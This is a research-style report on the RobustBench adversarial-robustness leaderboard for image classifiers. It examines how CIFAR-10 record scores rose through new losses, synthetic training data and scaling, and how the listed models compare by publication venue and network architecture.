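The scores for 2018 and 2019 all come from later re-evaluation, because AutoAttack dates from 2020. In 2019, some rival models had greatly inflated published scores, so a reader could not easily have told which model led. RobustBench's front page from about November 2020 already lists TRADES and Mądry and colleagues' model with their present scores, and Gowal and colleagues' model in first place. From then on, the series is close to what readers saw at the time.

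### A new loss and more real images

TRADES used the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues and no additional images, so its 9-point gain is the table's best evidence that a change of method can raise the record without more resources. Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images. For each image x with label y, TRADES minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\beta\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

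The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) to measure how far an attack can move the model's predicted probabilities from those for the unaltered image. The trainer chooses β, and a larger value puts more weight on stability under attack. The comparison with Mądry and colleagues is not perfectly controlled, because the table does not record training schedules and the TRADES score is for ε = 0.031, or about 7.9/255, slightly below the usual limit. Bartoldson and colleagues still used the TRADES loss, with β = 5, for the 2024 record.

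The other gains of 2019 came with additional real images. Carmon and colleagues used unlabelled images in "Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness". An ordinary classifier predicts a label for each image, and adversarial training then treats the predictions as correct. This makes it easy to add images, because people don't have to label them by hand.

Gowal and colleagues' 6.34-point gain in 2020 had several causes, which other entries from the same paper help to separate. With additional real images, their WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.76%. Carmon and colleagues had used the same architecture, also with additional real images, so roughly half of the gain came from other changes in training and the rest from the larger network, a WideResNet-70-16. Without additional images, the larger network reached only 57.14%, 8.73 points less than the record. This was below the score of Carmon and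 colleagues' smaller model from the year before, even though Gowal and colleagues used the best training method of late 2020 and the largest network then on the board.

### Synthetic images

Collecting additional suitable photographs takes a lot of work, but an image generator can produce as many pictures as the available computing power allows. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) was an early study of whether robustness learned on synthetic images transfers to real ones, and of how to choose a generator. Most later work used diffusion models, which create a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The generator usually learns only from the 50,000 standard training images.

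Five entries with the same WideResNet-70-16 architecture and no additional real images show how much the scores changed:

| Date | Paper | Synthetic images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | None | 57.14% |
| Mar 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million | 64.20% |
| 2021 | "Improving Robustness using Generated Data" | 100 million | 66.10% |
| Mar 2022 | "LAS-AT" | None | 57.61% |
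| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 70.69% |

The two models trained without synthetic images are 17 months apart and differ by half a point. The best model trained with synthetic images scores 13 points higher. The number of images cannot be the only reason, since Wang and colleagues used half as many as the 2021 paper and scored 4.59 points more. Their title, "Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training", gives their explanation. These teams also changed other parts of the training, such as how they cropped and combined images, so the table alone can't isolate the effect of the synthetic images.

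In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. They varied only the share of synthetic images in the training data. With real images alone, the model had 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. Accuracy rose to 62.63% with 10% synthetic images and peaked at 73.77% with 90%. Synthetic images alone gave 73.56%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 77.16% to 94.41%. The model without synthetic images saw the same 50,000 images a thousand times, and Wu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to overfitting, which means learning the details of the training images instead of what the classes have in common. Transformers are especially prone to overfitting on small datasets, so the effect on a WideResNet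 may be smaller.

The record therefore owes much to progress in image generation. Researchers developed better generators to make realistic pictures, and robustness researchers discovered that adversarial training can use very large numbers of generated images. All ten of the highest-ranked entries either train on synthetic images directly or use a model trained on them, which they modify or combine with another model.

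### The standstill from late 2020 to 2022

Between October 2020 and the end of 2022, the record rose by 0.69 points, or 69 test images. That is about one standard error of the difference between two models tested on separate samples, so even this rise could be chance. More than 30 listed entries are dated between April 2021 and December 2022, and none took the lead. This standstill is visible only because of later corrections. If the leaderboard used only its AutoAttack score, the 2021 Neural ODE entry would rank ahead of both 2023 record holders.

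While the record stood still, the best score without additional real images rose from 57.14% to 66.10% in about a year, almost matching the record. Synthetic images were replacing real ones during this period, but they began to give better results than real images only when the generators improved. This progress was not visible in the top score, which stayed flat for two years and then rose 4 points in 2023, although the approach behind the rise had been on the leaderboard since March 2021.

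### Scaling laws for robustness

By 2023 the obvious way to raise the score was to use a larger network and more synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked how much higher this could push the score. They used scaling laws, a technique from research on language models. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data.

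Adversarial training makes such experiments expensive. Ordinary training costs about as much per image as three forward passes, a forward pass being one calculation from image to label. With ten attack steps and the TRADES loss, the cost is 27 forward passes:

- The attack takes 20, because each step needs one pass forward and one gradient calculation of about the same cost.
- One more pass provides the predictions for the unaltered image, which the attack tries to move away from.
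- The loss takes another two passes, one for the unaltered image and one for the attacked image.
- The gradient for the weights, calculated over both images, takes the equivalent of four.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They varied the quality of the images as well, using seven generator settings. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and would be 0 for a perfect match. The settings ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. In total, the study included 238 training runs. The second of its three scaling laws can be written as

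$$L = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{s}}{D^{r}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{t}$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they fitted to the runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third does not shrink with either, so it sets a floor, and only better images can lower it. The formula also predicted the losses for two generator settings that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fitting.

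The formula gives the best way to use a fixed amount of compute. When the images are good, the number of weights should grow roughly as compute to the power of 0.48 and the number of images as compute to the power of 0.52. Ten times as much compute thus calls for a network about three times as large and slightly more than three times as many images. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' network, with 267 million weights, was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. They then used more compute to train a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples, drawn mainly from 300 million different synthetic images, and reached 73.71%.

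The two results split the 3.02-point gain over Wang and colleagues. At equal compute, a better balance between network size and data, together with somewhat better images, gained 0.90 points. The remaining 2.12 points came with more compute. The first part is an improvement in method even for people with no interest in the record, because smaller networks also take less compute to run after training.

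### The predicted ceiling near 90%

If N and D grow without limit and the synthetic images are perfect, the loss falls to the constant E. A second fitted curve converts this loss into a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. This is several hundred million times as many as their record run, which used a little over 10²¹, and would take 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024 about 3,000 years. The team concludes that scaling alone is impractical and that progress needs more efficient training and better architectures.

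To find out where the ceiling comes from, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, rating their confidence in each answer as high or low. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, also labelled the attacked versions. The three people recognised about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 recognised 44%. If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling from the scaling law.

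Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. On 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the model, because the attack had in effect drawn an object of another class. In the rest, no object was clear. Earlier research they cite found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Faint noise doesn't fool a robust network, so an attack on it has to change features that people also use.

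Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49% instead of 73.71%, and the human estimate would be 96.46%. The usual score would then overstate the field's distance from human performance. However, the revised figure is not comparable with other entries. The participants examined only images that this model had got wrong, so removing some could only raise its score. A different model would have different attacked images and a different set of invalid ones.

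The estimate of human accuracy could be too high or too low. Bartoldson et al. acknowledge that three colleagues are a very small sample, and they put some of the images online as a quiz to collect more answers. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and attacks designed to fool people would presumably lower human accuracy further. But accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the originals, which implies that the participants also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. About 3 of the nearly 10 points of human error therefore come from small, blurry pictures that were hard to recognise before any attack.

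The ceiling depends on the form of the scaling law. Two of the study's three laws include a constant floor on the loss, and the third, a simple power law, does not. For images from one of the better generators, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations. The other two put the floor for the same images at 0.55 and 0.56, so the power law predicts a lower loss from a finite training run than the other two allow with infinite resources. Bartoldson and colleagues consider the three laws broadly consistent, and they are within the tested range, but data from that range cannot show which form holds nine orders of magnitude beyond it. All the networks were WideResNets and all the tests used CIFAR-10, so a different architecture could also have a different floor. The agreement between the scaling law and the human study makes a limit near 90% plausible, but neither result is precise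 enough to confirm the other.

The more practical prediction, that further gains will be slow and expensive, needs much less extrapolation. It also fits the record so far.

### Synthetic images that resemble the test images

In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) question whether the gains from synthetic data are as large as they look. They report three findings:

1. Large synthetic datasets contain images that are much more similar to the test images than the original training images are. They measured similarity between the features that a network extracts, which reflect content better than raw pixel values do.
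2. The test images that benefit most from synthetic training data are the ones with the most similar synthetic counterparts.
3. A small part of a synthetic dataset, such as the 1% most similar to the test images, can give about the same robust accuracy as the whole.

They call this an "Implicit Information Advantage". In their view, models effectively train on near-duplicates of the test images, so the leaderboard may overestimate how well robustness carries over to new images.

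Pan and colleagues attribute the similarity between generated and test images to the number of images generated, since a generator that draws enough pictures from a distribution will produce some that are close to any given picture from it. They don't claim that test images leaked into the generator's training data, which would make the scores invalid. Fifty million images is a thousand times the size of the standard training set. The same number of new photographs of the same kind would also include close matches for most test images, and a model that learned from them would have a legitimate advantage.

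The second finding has a similar explanation. A typical picture of a ship has many close neighbours in any large collection and is easier to classify than an unusual one. The third finding is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that 99% of the synthetic images add little to the score. But finding the most similar 1% requires looking at the test images, so the selected subset contains information about the test set that a random 1% would not. For a different test set, a different 1% might work as well. In that case, the full dataset would be useful because nobody knows in advance which images a model will have to classify.

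All three findings are consistent with real generalization but don't prove it. Researchers could settle the question by collecting new photographs in the same way as the originals, attacking the listed models on them, and comparing the lead that synthetic data gives on the old and new images. If the lead were smaller on the new images, the current scores would be inflated.

Some theoretical work suggests that synthetic images can help for other reasons. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022) simulated classification with data drawn from normal distributions. A classifier trained only on synthetic data, whose mean the researchers had moved further out than that of the real data, had better clean and robust accuracy than one trained on real samples. The most useful training data in this simulation were therefore deliberately unlike the test data. However,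 the setting is very simple and gives little indication of how much of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from the same effect.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

The CIFAR-10 table has stopped growing, although the website and the software package are still available. In July 2026, Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) compared 186 RobustBench models from four tracks with ordinarily trained ones, and noted that the newest of the 186 dated from 2024. The April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 table has no entry from 2025 or 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) gives the CIFAR-10 ranks of four models as 1st, 5th, 9th and 43rd, the same as in the April copy. A new entry in the top 42 would have moved at least one of them, unless the paper's ranks were already out of date.

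At a 2025 conference, Wu and colleagues reported that their vision transformers scored 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% clean accuracy. That is 1.26 points above the 2024 record, or about two standard errors if the scores are treated as coming from separate samples. They describe the gain as 3.9 points over the previous best, but they compared their score with Peng and colleagues' 71.07%. They also measured the score themselves, so it is weaker evidence than a score listed on the leaderboard.

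Much of Wu and colleagues' gain came from longer training. Their smaller transformer reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs, each equivalent to one pass through the standard training set. A larger transformer reached 72.17% with the same training, and tripling the smaller one's training raised its score to 72.52%. Reaching 74.97% took both the larger network and 10,000 epochs. At the usual 50,000 images per epoch, that is 500 million training samples, the same number Bartoldson and colleagues used. The result shows that a record score doesn't require a WideResNet, but it isn't evidence that a record now takes less compute.

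According to *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025), AutoAttack takes about 115 hours to test one of the two leading CIFAR-10 models and 177 hours to test the other on a single Tesla V100, an older data-centre processor. This may discourage submissions, but there is no direct evidence that it explains the missing entries.

Most recent papers don't compete for the record. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares several add-on methods using WideResNet-34-10, the architecture that TRADES used in 2019. One 2026 method in the comparison reaches only about 48% to 50% under the strictest attacks, less than TRADES itself. Such a test can still show that an add-on improves a given baseline, and a university group can afford it. But the improvement won't raise the top score unless someone combines the add-on with hundreds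 of millions of synthetic images. Other new defences don't meet the leaderboard's entry rules. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) proposes a network that starts from random internal states. Its main test therefore uses a version of AutoAttack for randomized models that averages over 20 runs, and the results are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

The flat record score since 2024 is weak evidence that research has stalled, because the leaderboard does not list the one higher score that has been claimed and would not have listed a useful idea that researchers had tested only on a small network.

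### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Wang and colleagues' 2023 model holds the RobustBench record on CIFAR-100, at 42.66%. Gowal and colleagues had reached 36.88% in October 2020 by training with additional real images, and no entry beat that for more than two years. Their architecture scored 30.03% without the additional images. Wu and colleagues claim 44.07% for their larger transformer, which RobustBench does not list.

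The highest AutoAttack accuracy Bunzel reports for ImageNet is 62.12%, from a large transformer with the MeanSparse operator. Under stronger attacks, the leading MeanSparse models on both CIFAR tracks are less accurate than the networks they modify, so the earlier ImageNet record of 59.56% may be more reliable. Only one of the 30 models on the ImageNet track used additional data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) credits the strong ImageNet results to larger and newer network designs, and the CIFAR-10 records to 50 million additional images.

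## Where the listed models were published

The RobustBench table lists the venue (conference, journal or website) where each model's paper appeared. Sorting by venue seems to show which conferences publish the most robust models, and Croce and colleagues plotted 54 models by venue in their paper. If the pattern were real, a venue's name would be a useful sign of quality. The column also shows which parts of the literature the table draws on, and therefore whether a rising score reflects progress across the field.

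### The tally

The figures below group the 98 entries on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track by venue. They were tallied for this report from the April 2026 copy of the RobustBench table, which does not summarize entries by venue. Accuracy here means best known robust accuracy.

| Venue | Entries | Papers | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 25 | 13 | 57.61% | 73.10% |
| NeurIPS | 24 | 18 | 56.63% | 67.73% |
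| ICLR | 14 | 12 | 49.22% | 63.89% |
| ICML | 10 | 7 | 62.20% | 73.71% |
| OpenReview | 6 | 3 | 57.38% | 62.83% |
| ICCV | 5 | 4 | 34.95% | 53.57% |
| American Control Conference | 2 | 1 | 60.04% | 60.41% |
| *Pattern Recognition* | 2 | 1 | 57.70% | 58.09% |
| ECCV | 2 | 1 | 54.55% | 58.04% |
| CVPR | 2 | 2 | 45.03% | 51.56% |
| Six others | 1 each | 1 each | – | 40.41% to 71.07% |

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the leading machine-learning conferences, and ICCV, ECCV and CVPR are their counterparts in computer vision. arXiv is a server that posts preprints without peer review. Conferences and workshops use the OpenReview website to handle submissions, so you can't tell from the label alone whether reviewers accepted a paper. The six venues with one entry each are BMVC (the British Machine Vision Conference), the journals TMLR and SIMODS, the conferences IJCAI and ASP-DAC, and GitHub, where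 the entry is a software library.

Only arXiv, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML have enough entries for a comparison to be worth attempting. The other twelve venues have six entries or fewer each. Taken at face value, ICML's models are 13 points more robust than ICLR's. The much smaller BMVC has a higher figure than both, but it comes from a single model.

### Publication year and repeated entries

Newer models are generally more robust, so a venue's median depends on when its papers appeared. Median robust accuracy is 43.15% for entries dated 2019, 53.34% for 2020, 60.73% for 2021, 57.81% for 2022 and 68.50% for 2024. ICML has two entries from each of 2019, 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Half of the ICLR entries date from 2020, and only one is later than 2022.

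The number of models per paper also affects a venue's median. Twenty papers supply 50 of the 98 entries. Rebuffi and colleagues' 2021 preprint supplies five, from 56.66% for a small network to 66.56% for a large one. A team that lists its small networks as well as its large one lowers its venue's median, even though they all use the same method.

The next table gives recalculated medians for the four large groups. The last row gives the median difference after subtracting the median for each entry's year from its score.

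| Calculation | ICML | NeurIPS | arXiv | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 62.20% | 56.63% | 57.61% | 49.22% |
| Best entry of each paper | 54.92% | 54.89% | 57.71% | 43.76% |
| All entries except 2020 | 65.33% | 57.45% | 59.22% | 59.64% |
| Best entry of each paper, except 2020 | 63.35% | 56.03% | 61.55% | 59.64% |
| Difference from the year's median, in points | +3.2 | +1.3 | 0.0 | −5.7 |

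The order of the venues changes from row to row. ICML leads NeurIPS by more than 5 points when every entry counts, but by only 0.03 when each paper counts once, and arXiv then leads both. ICLR is last when every entry counts and second when the 2020 entries are excluded. A real difference in quality between venues should not depend so much on reasonable choices about how to count.

In the list of downloadable models that Croce and colleagues maintain, the median robust accuracy on the CIFAR-100 track is 32.07% for models from ICML, 31.99% for those from arXiv and 31.88% for those from NeurIPS. The track has only one entry from ICLR.

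### ICLR and ICML

The largest gap among the four large groups is 12.98 points, between ICML and ICLR. It falls to 5.69 points when the 2020 entries are excluded, and to 3.71 when each paper is also counted only once. Five papers from each venue then remain, and the ICML paper scores higher in 17 of the 25 possible ICML-ICLR pairs. Randomly shuffling the venue labels would produce an imbalance at least this large, in either direction, about 42% of the time.

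ICML's remaining lead depends on two papers, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Bartoldson and colleagues. They set records in 2023 and 2024 using large networks and tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images. The other three ICML papers have best scores of 63.35%, 54.92% and 53.08%, which as a group are no better than the scores of the five ICLR papers.

The gaps are also smaller between individual models that are more alike. In 2022, an ICML model with a WideResNet-28-10 and 1 million synthetic images reached 61.04%, while an ICLR model with a slightly deeper network and 10 million images reached 60.27%. In 2023, two WideResNet-28-10 models reached 67.31% at ICML and 63.89% at ICLR. The ICML model used twice as many synthetic images, so even that difference may have little to do with the conference.

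The ICLR entries from 2020 are weak even for their year, with a median of 41.44%, compared with 54.96% for the six NeurIPS entries and about 53.5% for the two from ICML. This is partly because ICLR takes place in spring and receives its papers the previous autumn, so its 2020 papers were complete in 2019, before AutoAttack existed. The ICLR median is close to the 43.15% for entries dated 2019.

Some of these papers also had goals other than a high score. One was meant to make adversarial training fast and used a small network, which reached 43.21%. Another was meant to achieve provable robustness and trained the five-layer network. Ranking venues by median robust accuracy counts both results against the venue, although each paper may have met its own goal.

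### Where the records appeared

Of the nine models in the record series since 2018, four appeared at ICML, two on arXiv, and one each at ICLR, NeurIPS and BMVC. The ICLR paper, by Mądry and colleagues, is the starting point of the series, so no ICLR paper has raised the record since.

The two preprints, by Gowal and colleagues and by Rebuffi and colleagues, held first place from October 2020 until 2023, longer than any peer-reviewed paper in the series up to then. The BMVC paper by Peng and colleagues later took the lead from an ICML paper. Of the current top ten entries, four are from ICML, two are preprints, and one each is from NeurIPS, BMVC, TMLR and SIMODS.

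Anyone who followed only the leading conferences would have missed the record-holding models for more than two years. But there are too few records to rank the venues, since most came from a few teams that had the resources for large networks and, later, large synthetic datasets.

### Errors in the venue column

All these comparisons assume that the labels are right. The benchmark program writes a model's accuracies to a file automatically, but, as Croce and colleagues explain in their instructions, someone has to fill in the other fields by hand, including the venue. The labels in their own tables sometimes conflict:

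- Two models from Wang and colleagues' 2023 paper are two rows apart in the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 table. One has the label "arXiv, Feb 2023" and the other "ICML 2023".
- One model by Addepalli and colleagues has the label "ECCV 2022" on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track. On the corruptions track, the same model appears under an earlier title as "arXiv, Apr 2021". Its CIFAR-100 counterpart has "OpenReview, Jun 2021".
- A later paper from the same team has the label "NeurIPS 2022" in one table and "CVPRW 2022", a workshop, in another.

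Labels also change when a preprint passes peer review, though not consistently. Of the 45 models on RobustBench's front page in late 2020, twelve had an arXiv label, and three of these have new labels today. "Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training" is now labeled ICLR 2021, and the two models from "Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training" are labeled ICCV 2021. The other nine still have their arXiv labels.

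A second copy of the table, from 2024 and with 94 entries, survives because Carlini pasted it into a test question for language models in *Initial Query*. The ensemble MixedNUTS was labelled arXiv in that copy and is now labelled TMLR. The labels on two models from "Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss" have changed from "arXiv, May 2023" to "NeurIPS 2024". The new label makes the method look more than a year newer, so mislabelling also affects any attempt to correct for publication year.

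Other arXiv labels may also be out of date. Three likely candidates are "LAS-AT", "Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?" and "Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness", whose labels date from 2020 to 2022. If all three have since appeared at conferences, four entries belong in other groups. The arXiv median would hardly change, from 57.61% to 57.58%, but two or three more entries could make a group as small as ICCV or CVPR look quite different.

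New entries can have a larger effect than corrected labels. Between the 2024 copy and the present table, ICML gained two models, both from one paper by Bartoldson and colleagues. They raised ICML's median from 58.0% to 62.2%, which accounts for about a third of its present 13-point lead over ICLR.

### Peer review and failed defences

Five entries have a best known robust accuracy below 10%:

| Defence | Venue | Best known robust accuracy |
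|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | ICLR 2020 | 7.40% |
| Manifold regularization | arXiv, Mar 2020 | 1.35% |
| Restricting the hidden space | ICCV 2019 | 0.28% |
| Jacobian regularization | ICLR 2020 | 0.26% |
| ClusTR | arXiv, Jun 2020 | 0.00% |

Three of the five entries that failed had passed peer review at leading conferences. Reviewed venues account for 66 of the 98 entries in the table, so 4.5% of reviewed entries failed, compared with 6.3% of the others. Five failures are too few to show whether these rates really differ, and the small difference gives no reason to trust a defence because a conference accepted it.

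The reviewed models also aren't more robust overall. Their median score is 55.79%, compared with 57.60% for the entries from arXiv, OpenReview and GitHub. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about a model's score from its venue. The difference doesn't mean that preprints are better, because the groups also differ in age and network size.

Reviewers usually judge the written paper without attacking the model themselves, so they can notice an overstated result only if the paper's own tests look weak. The k-winners-take-all paper claimed a score of 52.4%, which later attacks refuted. The paper on Jacobian regularization claimed only 15.5%, so a high score cannot explain why reviewers accepted it. They may have valued the idea for other reasons.

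Conferences still accepted papers on models with overstated robustness after AutoAttack became available. The Neural ODE model, whose AutoAttack score was 7 points too high, appeared at NeurIPS in 2021. RobustBench marks that score as potentially unreliable, which readers could not tell from the venue label alone. The MeanSparse models, which needed similar corrections, came from a preprint.

The ranking does not depend on reviewers' judgement, since models from preprints and conference papers face the same attacks. These attacks test a listed model's robustness much more directly than conference acceptance does, but they provide no information about the many models that are never listed.

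### How models reach the table

The organisers collected many of the earliest entries themselves for the AutoAttack study. Later growth has depended more on volunteers. Croce and colleagues ask researchers to run the benchmark program, open a request on the project's GitHub page and fill in a template. Researchers can share the trained network publicly, which adds it to a downloadable collection called the Model Zoo, or send it privately by email, in which case it appears only on the leaderboard.

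The change in recruitment probably affected which models appear. Robust accuracy is below 50% for 21 of the 45 models on the 2020 front page, but for only three of the 53 entries added since then. All five failed defences were already listed in 2020. Methods improved after that, but the figures could also reflect who chooses to submit. A team can run AutoAttack before deciding, and has little reason to submit a defence it finds broken.

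The disappearance of very low scores from the table is not good evidence that researchers stopped producing broken defences. "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" introduced a defence in 2024 that failed as badly as some of the early ones, but it was not eligible for the table.

The Model Zoo is even more selective. It contains 75 of the 98 models on this track, and none below 41.44% robust accuracy. All five failed defences are missing, as is Mądry and colleagues' original network. All ten ICML models are included, and the eight ICLR models in the collection have a median of 57.97%, so the gap between the two conferences' medians shrinks from 12.98 to 4.23 points. Researchers who study the downloadable models for convenience would get a much better impression of ICLR's record than the full table gives.

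### The table beside the wider literature

The 98 entries come from 68 papers, counting the GitHub library as one. In a reading guide last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) described his public list of papers on adversarial examples as unfiltered and said it had more than 1,000 papers. By September 2025, when he stopped updating it, the list had 13,697.

A research group at Waseda University in Tokyo has continued the list using a classifier trained on Carlini's entries, which searches new arXiv submissions every week (Waseda University, *New pages*). By 1 September 2026, the group's list (Waseda University, 2026) contained 2,806 more papers, bringing the combined total to about 16,500. The leaderboard's 68 papers are 0.4% of that total.

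This percentage makes the table look less representative than it is, because most of the listed papers could never have produced an entry. Many propose attacks, and many concern other systems or other threats. The Waseda University list for August 2026, for example, includes attacks on chatbots, malware detectors and robots. The list shows every paper that the classifier scores at 40% or higher, so some may not belong. Even so, research on adversarial training, the leaderboard's main method, has continued without appearing there. The August list includes several new papers on the method, while the CIFAR-10 table has no entry dated after 2024.

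A fairer comparison would count only papers that propose defences at the leading conferences. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, has the closest available figures. It found more than 400 papers on adversarial attacks and defences at six leading venues over three years. About 74% of those at machine-learning venues dealt with defences, compared with 40% at computer-vision venues. This gives roughly 160 to 300 defence papers, depending on how many appeared at each type of venue. The leaderboard has 32 papers from the six large conferences dated between 2018 and mid-2021. If the survey covered the same six, the leaderboard includes roughly 10% to 20% of their defence papers. Some of the rest would have been ineligible, for example because they used a different kind of data or tried to detect attacks instead of classifying the images correctly.

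The table's mix of venues looks fairly typical of machine-learning research. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR supply 37 of its 68 papers (54%). They also supply 28 of the 54 works (52%) selected in *Landseer* (2026), a study of defences for machine learning more generally. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), on how training data affect robustness, found 64 of its 77 papers at machine-learning venues. Work on tabular data is much more scattered. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) counted 53 publications across 46 venues. These surveys do not compare the robustness of the models in the papers they count, so they cannot confirm or refute any ranking of venues by robust accuracy.

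Seven of the 54 works in *Landseer* appeared at the four main computer-security conferences, but none of the 98 entries on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track is labeled with any of those conferences. The leaderboard mainly records how machine-learning researchers approach robustness. It includes much less work by security researchers, who more often start from a particular system and ask what a real attacker could do to it.

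## How much of robust accuracy architecture explains

RobustBench lists the network used for each score, and the networks near the top are mostly larger than those near the bottom. Rising top scores could therefore reflect better networks, better training or both. Controlled experiments on CIFAR-10 show that training matters more. Changing how a single network is trained has moved its robust accuracy by more than 10 points, whereas enlarging or redesigning a WideResNet has rarely gained more than 4. Architecture makes a bigger difference on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

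### The networks on each track

WideResNets dominate the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track. In RobustBench's April 2026 table, 74 of the 98 entries (counting two ensembles) use one, including all of the top 21. Another 19 use other residual networks, such as the much smaller ResNet-18. Only three are transformers, all XCiTs, and the best of them ranks 44th. WideResNets also appear in 30 of the 38 CIFAR-100 entries. On ImageNet, the leading models are ConvNeXts (convolutional networks that borrow ideas from transformers) and transformers such as Swin.

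Peng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Robust Principles* (2023) that the WideResNet, which dates from 2016, is still the convolutional network researchers study most in adversarial training. Part of its dominance is therefore habit. A team that wants to compare its method with earlier ones has good reason to use the same network.

A simple comparison of architectures across the table is misleading. The eight entries with an unmodified WideResNet-70-16 have a median robust accuracy of 65.0%, compared with 53.2% for the 22 with a WideResNet-34-10. But six of the eight larger networks trained on additional real or synthetic images, compared with two of the 22 smaller ones. The larger network also first appears in October 2020, when training methods had already improved. Among entries trained without additional images, the best WideResNet-34-10 scores 58.04%, slightly above the two WideResNet-70-16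 entries, which score 57.14% and 57.61%.

### Network size within one paper

Teams that submit several networks usually train them in similar ways, so comparing entries from one paper removes many of the differences other than architecture. The next table shows robust accuracy for papers that list networks in at least two of three common sizes, trained with the same kind and number of additional images.

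| Paper | Track | Additional images | PreActResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | CIFAR-10 | Real | – | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) | CIFAR-10 | 1 million synthetic | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| "Improving Robustness using Generated Data" (2021) | CIFAR-10 | 100 million synthetic | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |
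| "Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable" (2022) | CIFAR-10 | 1 million synthetic | – | 61.04% | 63.35% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) | CIFAR-100 | 1 million synthetic | 28.50% | 32.06% | 34.64% |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | CIFAR-100 | 50 million synthetic | – | 38.77% | 42.66% |

Moving from the PreActResNet-18 to the WideResNet-28-10 raises robust accuracy by 3.6 to 4.9 points. Moving from there to the WideResNet-70-16 adds another 2.3 to 3.9 points but takes about seven times as many weights (267 million instead of 37 million). Rebuffi and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-106-16, which scored 64.58%, only 0.38 points more than their WideResNet-70-16. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

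Larger networks seem to help less when a team has only the standard training images. With those images alone, Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-34-20 reached 56.82% robust accuracy and their larger WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14%. "LAS-AT" found a larger gap of 1.35 points between a WideResNet-34-10 and a WideResNet-70-16.

A larger network also takes more compute to train, even on the same images, so these comparisons do not separate the effect of size from that of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a smaller network trained on more images can score higher for the same amount of compute.

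### One network under many training methods

The opposite comparison fixes the network and varies the training. WideResNet-34-10 suits this best because it has the most entries. The table shows selected RobustBench results.

| Year | Paper | Additional images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | None | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | None | 53.08% |
| 2020 | "Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization" | None | 56.17% |
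| 2021 | "Helper-based Adversarial Training" | Real | 62.83% |
| 2022 | "Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds" | None | 58.04% |
| 2022 | "Robust Learning Meets Generative Models" | 10 million synthetic | 60.27% |
| 2024 | "Data filtering for efficient adversarial training" | None | 57.30% |

Robust accuracy rose by 16.2 points from the 2018 entry to the 2022 entry that used synthetic images, and by 18.8 points to the best entry, which used real images. Among entries that used no additional images, it rose by 14 points. Nine of those points came in a single year, with TRADES, and there has been no further gain since 2022.

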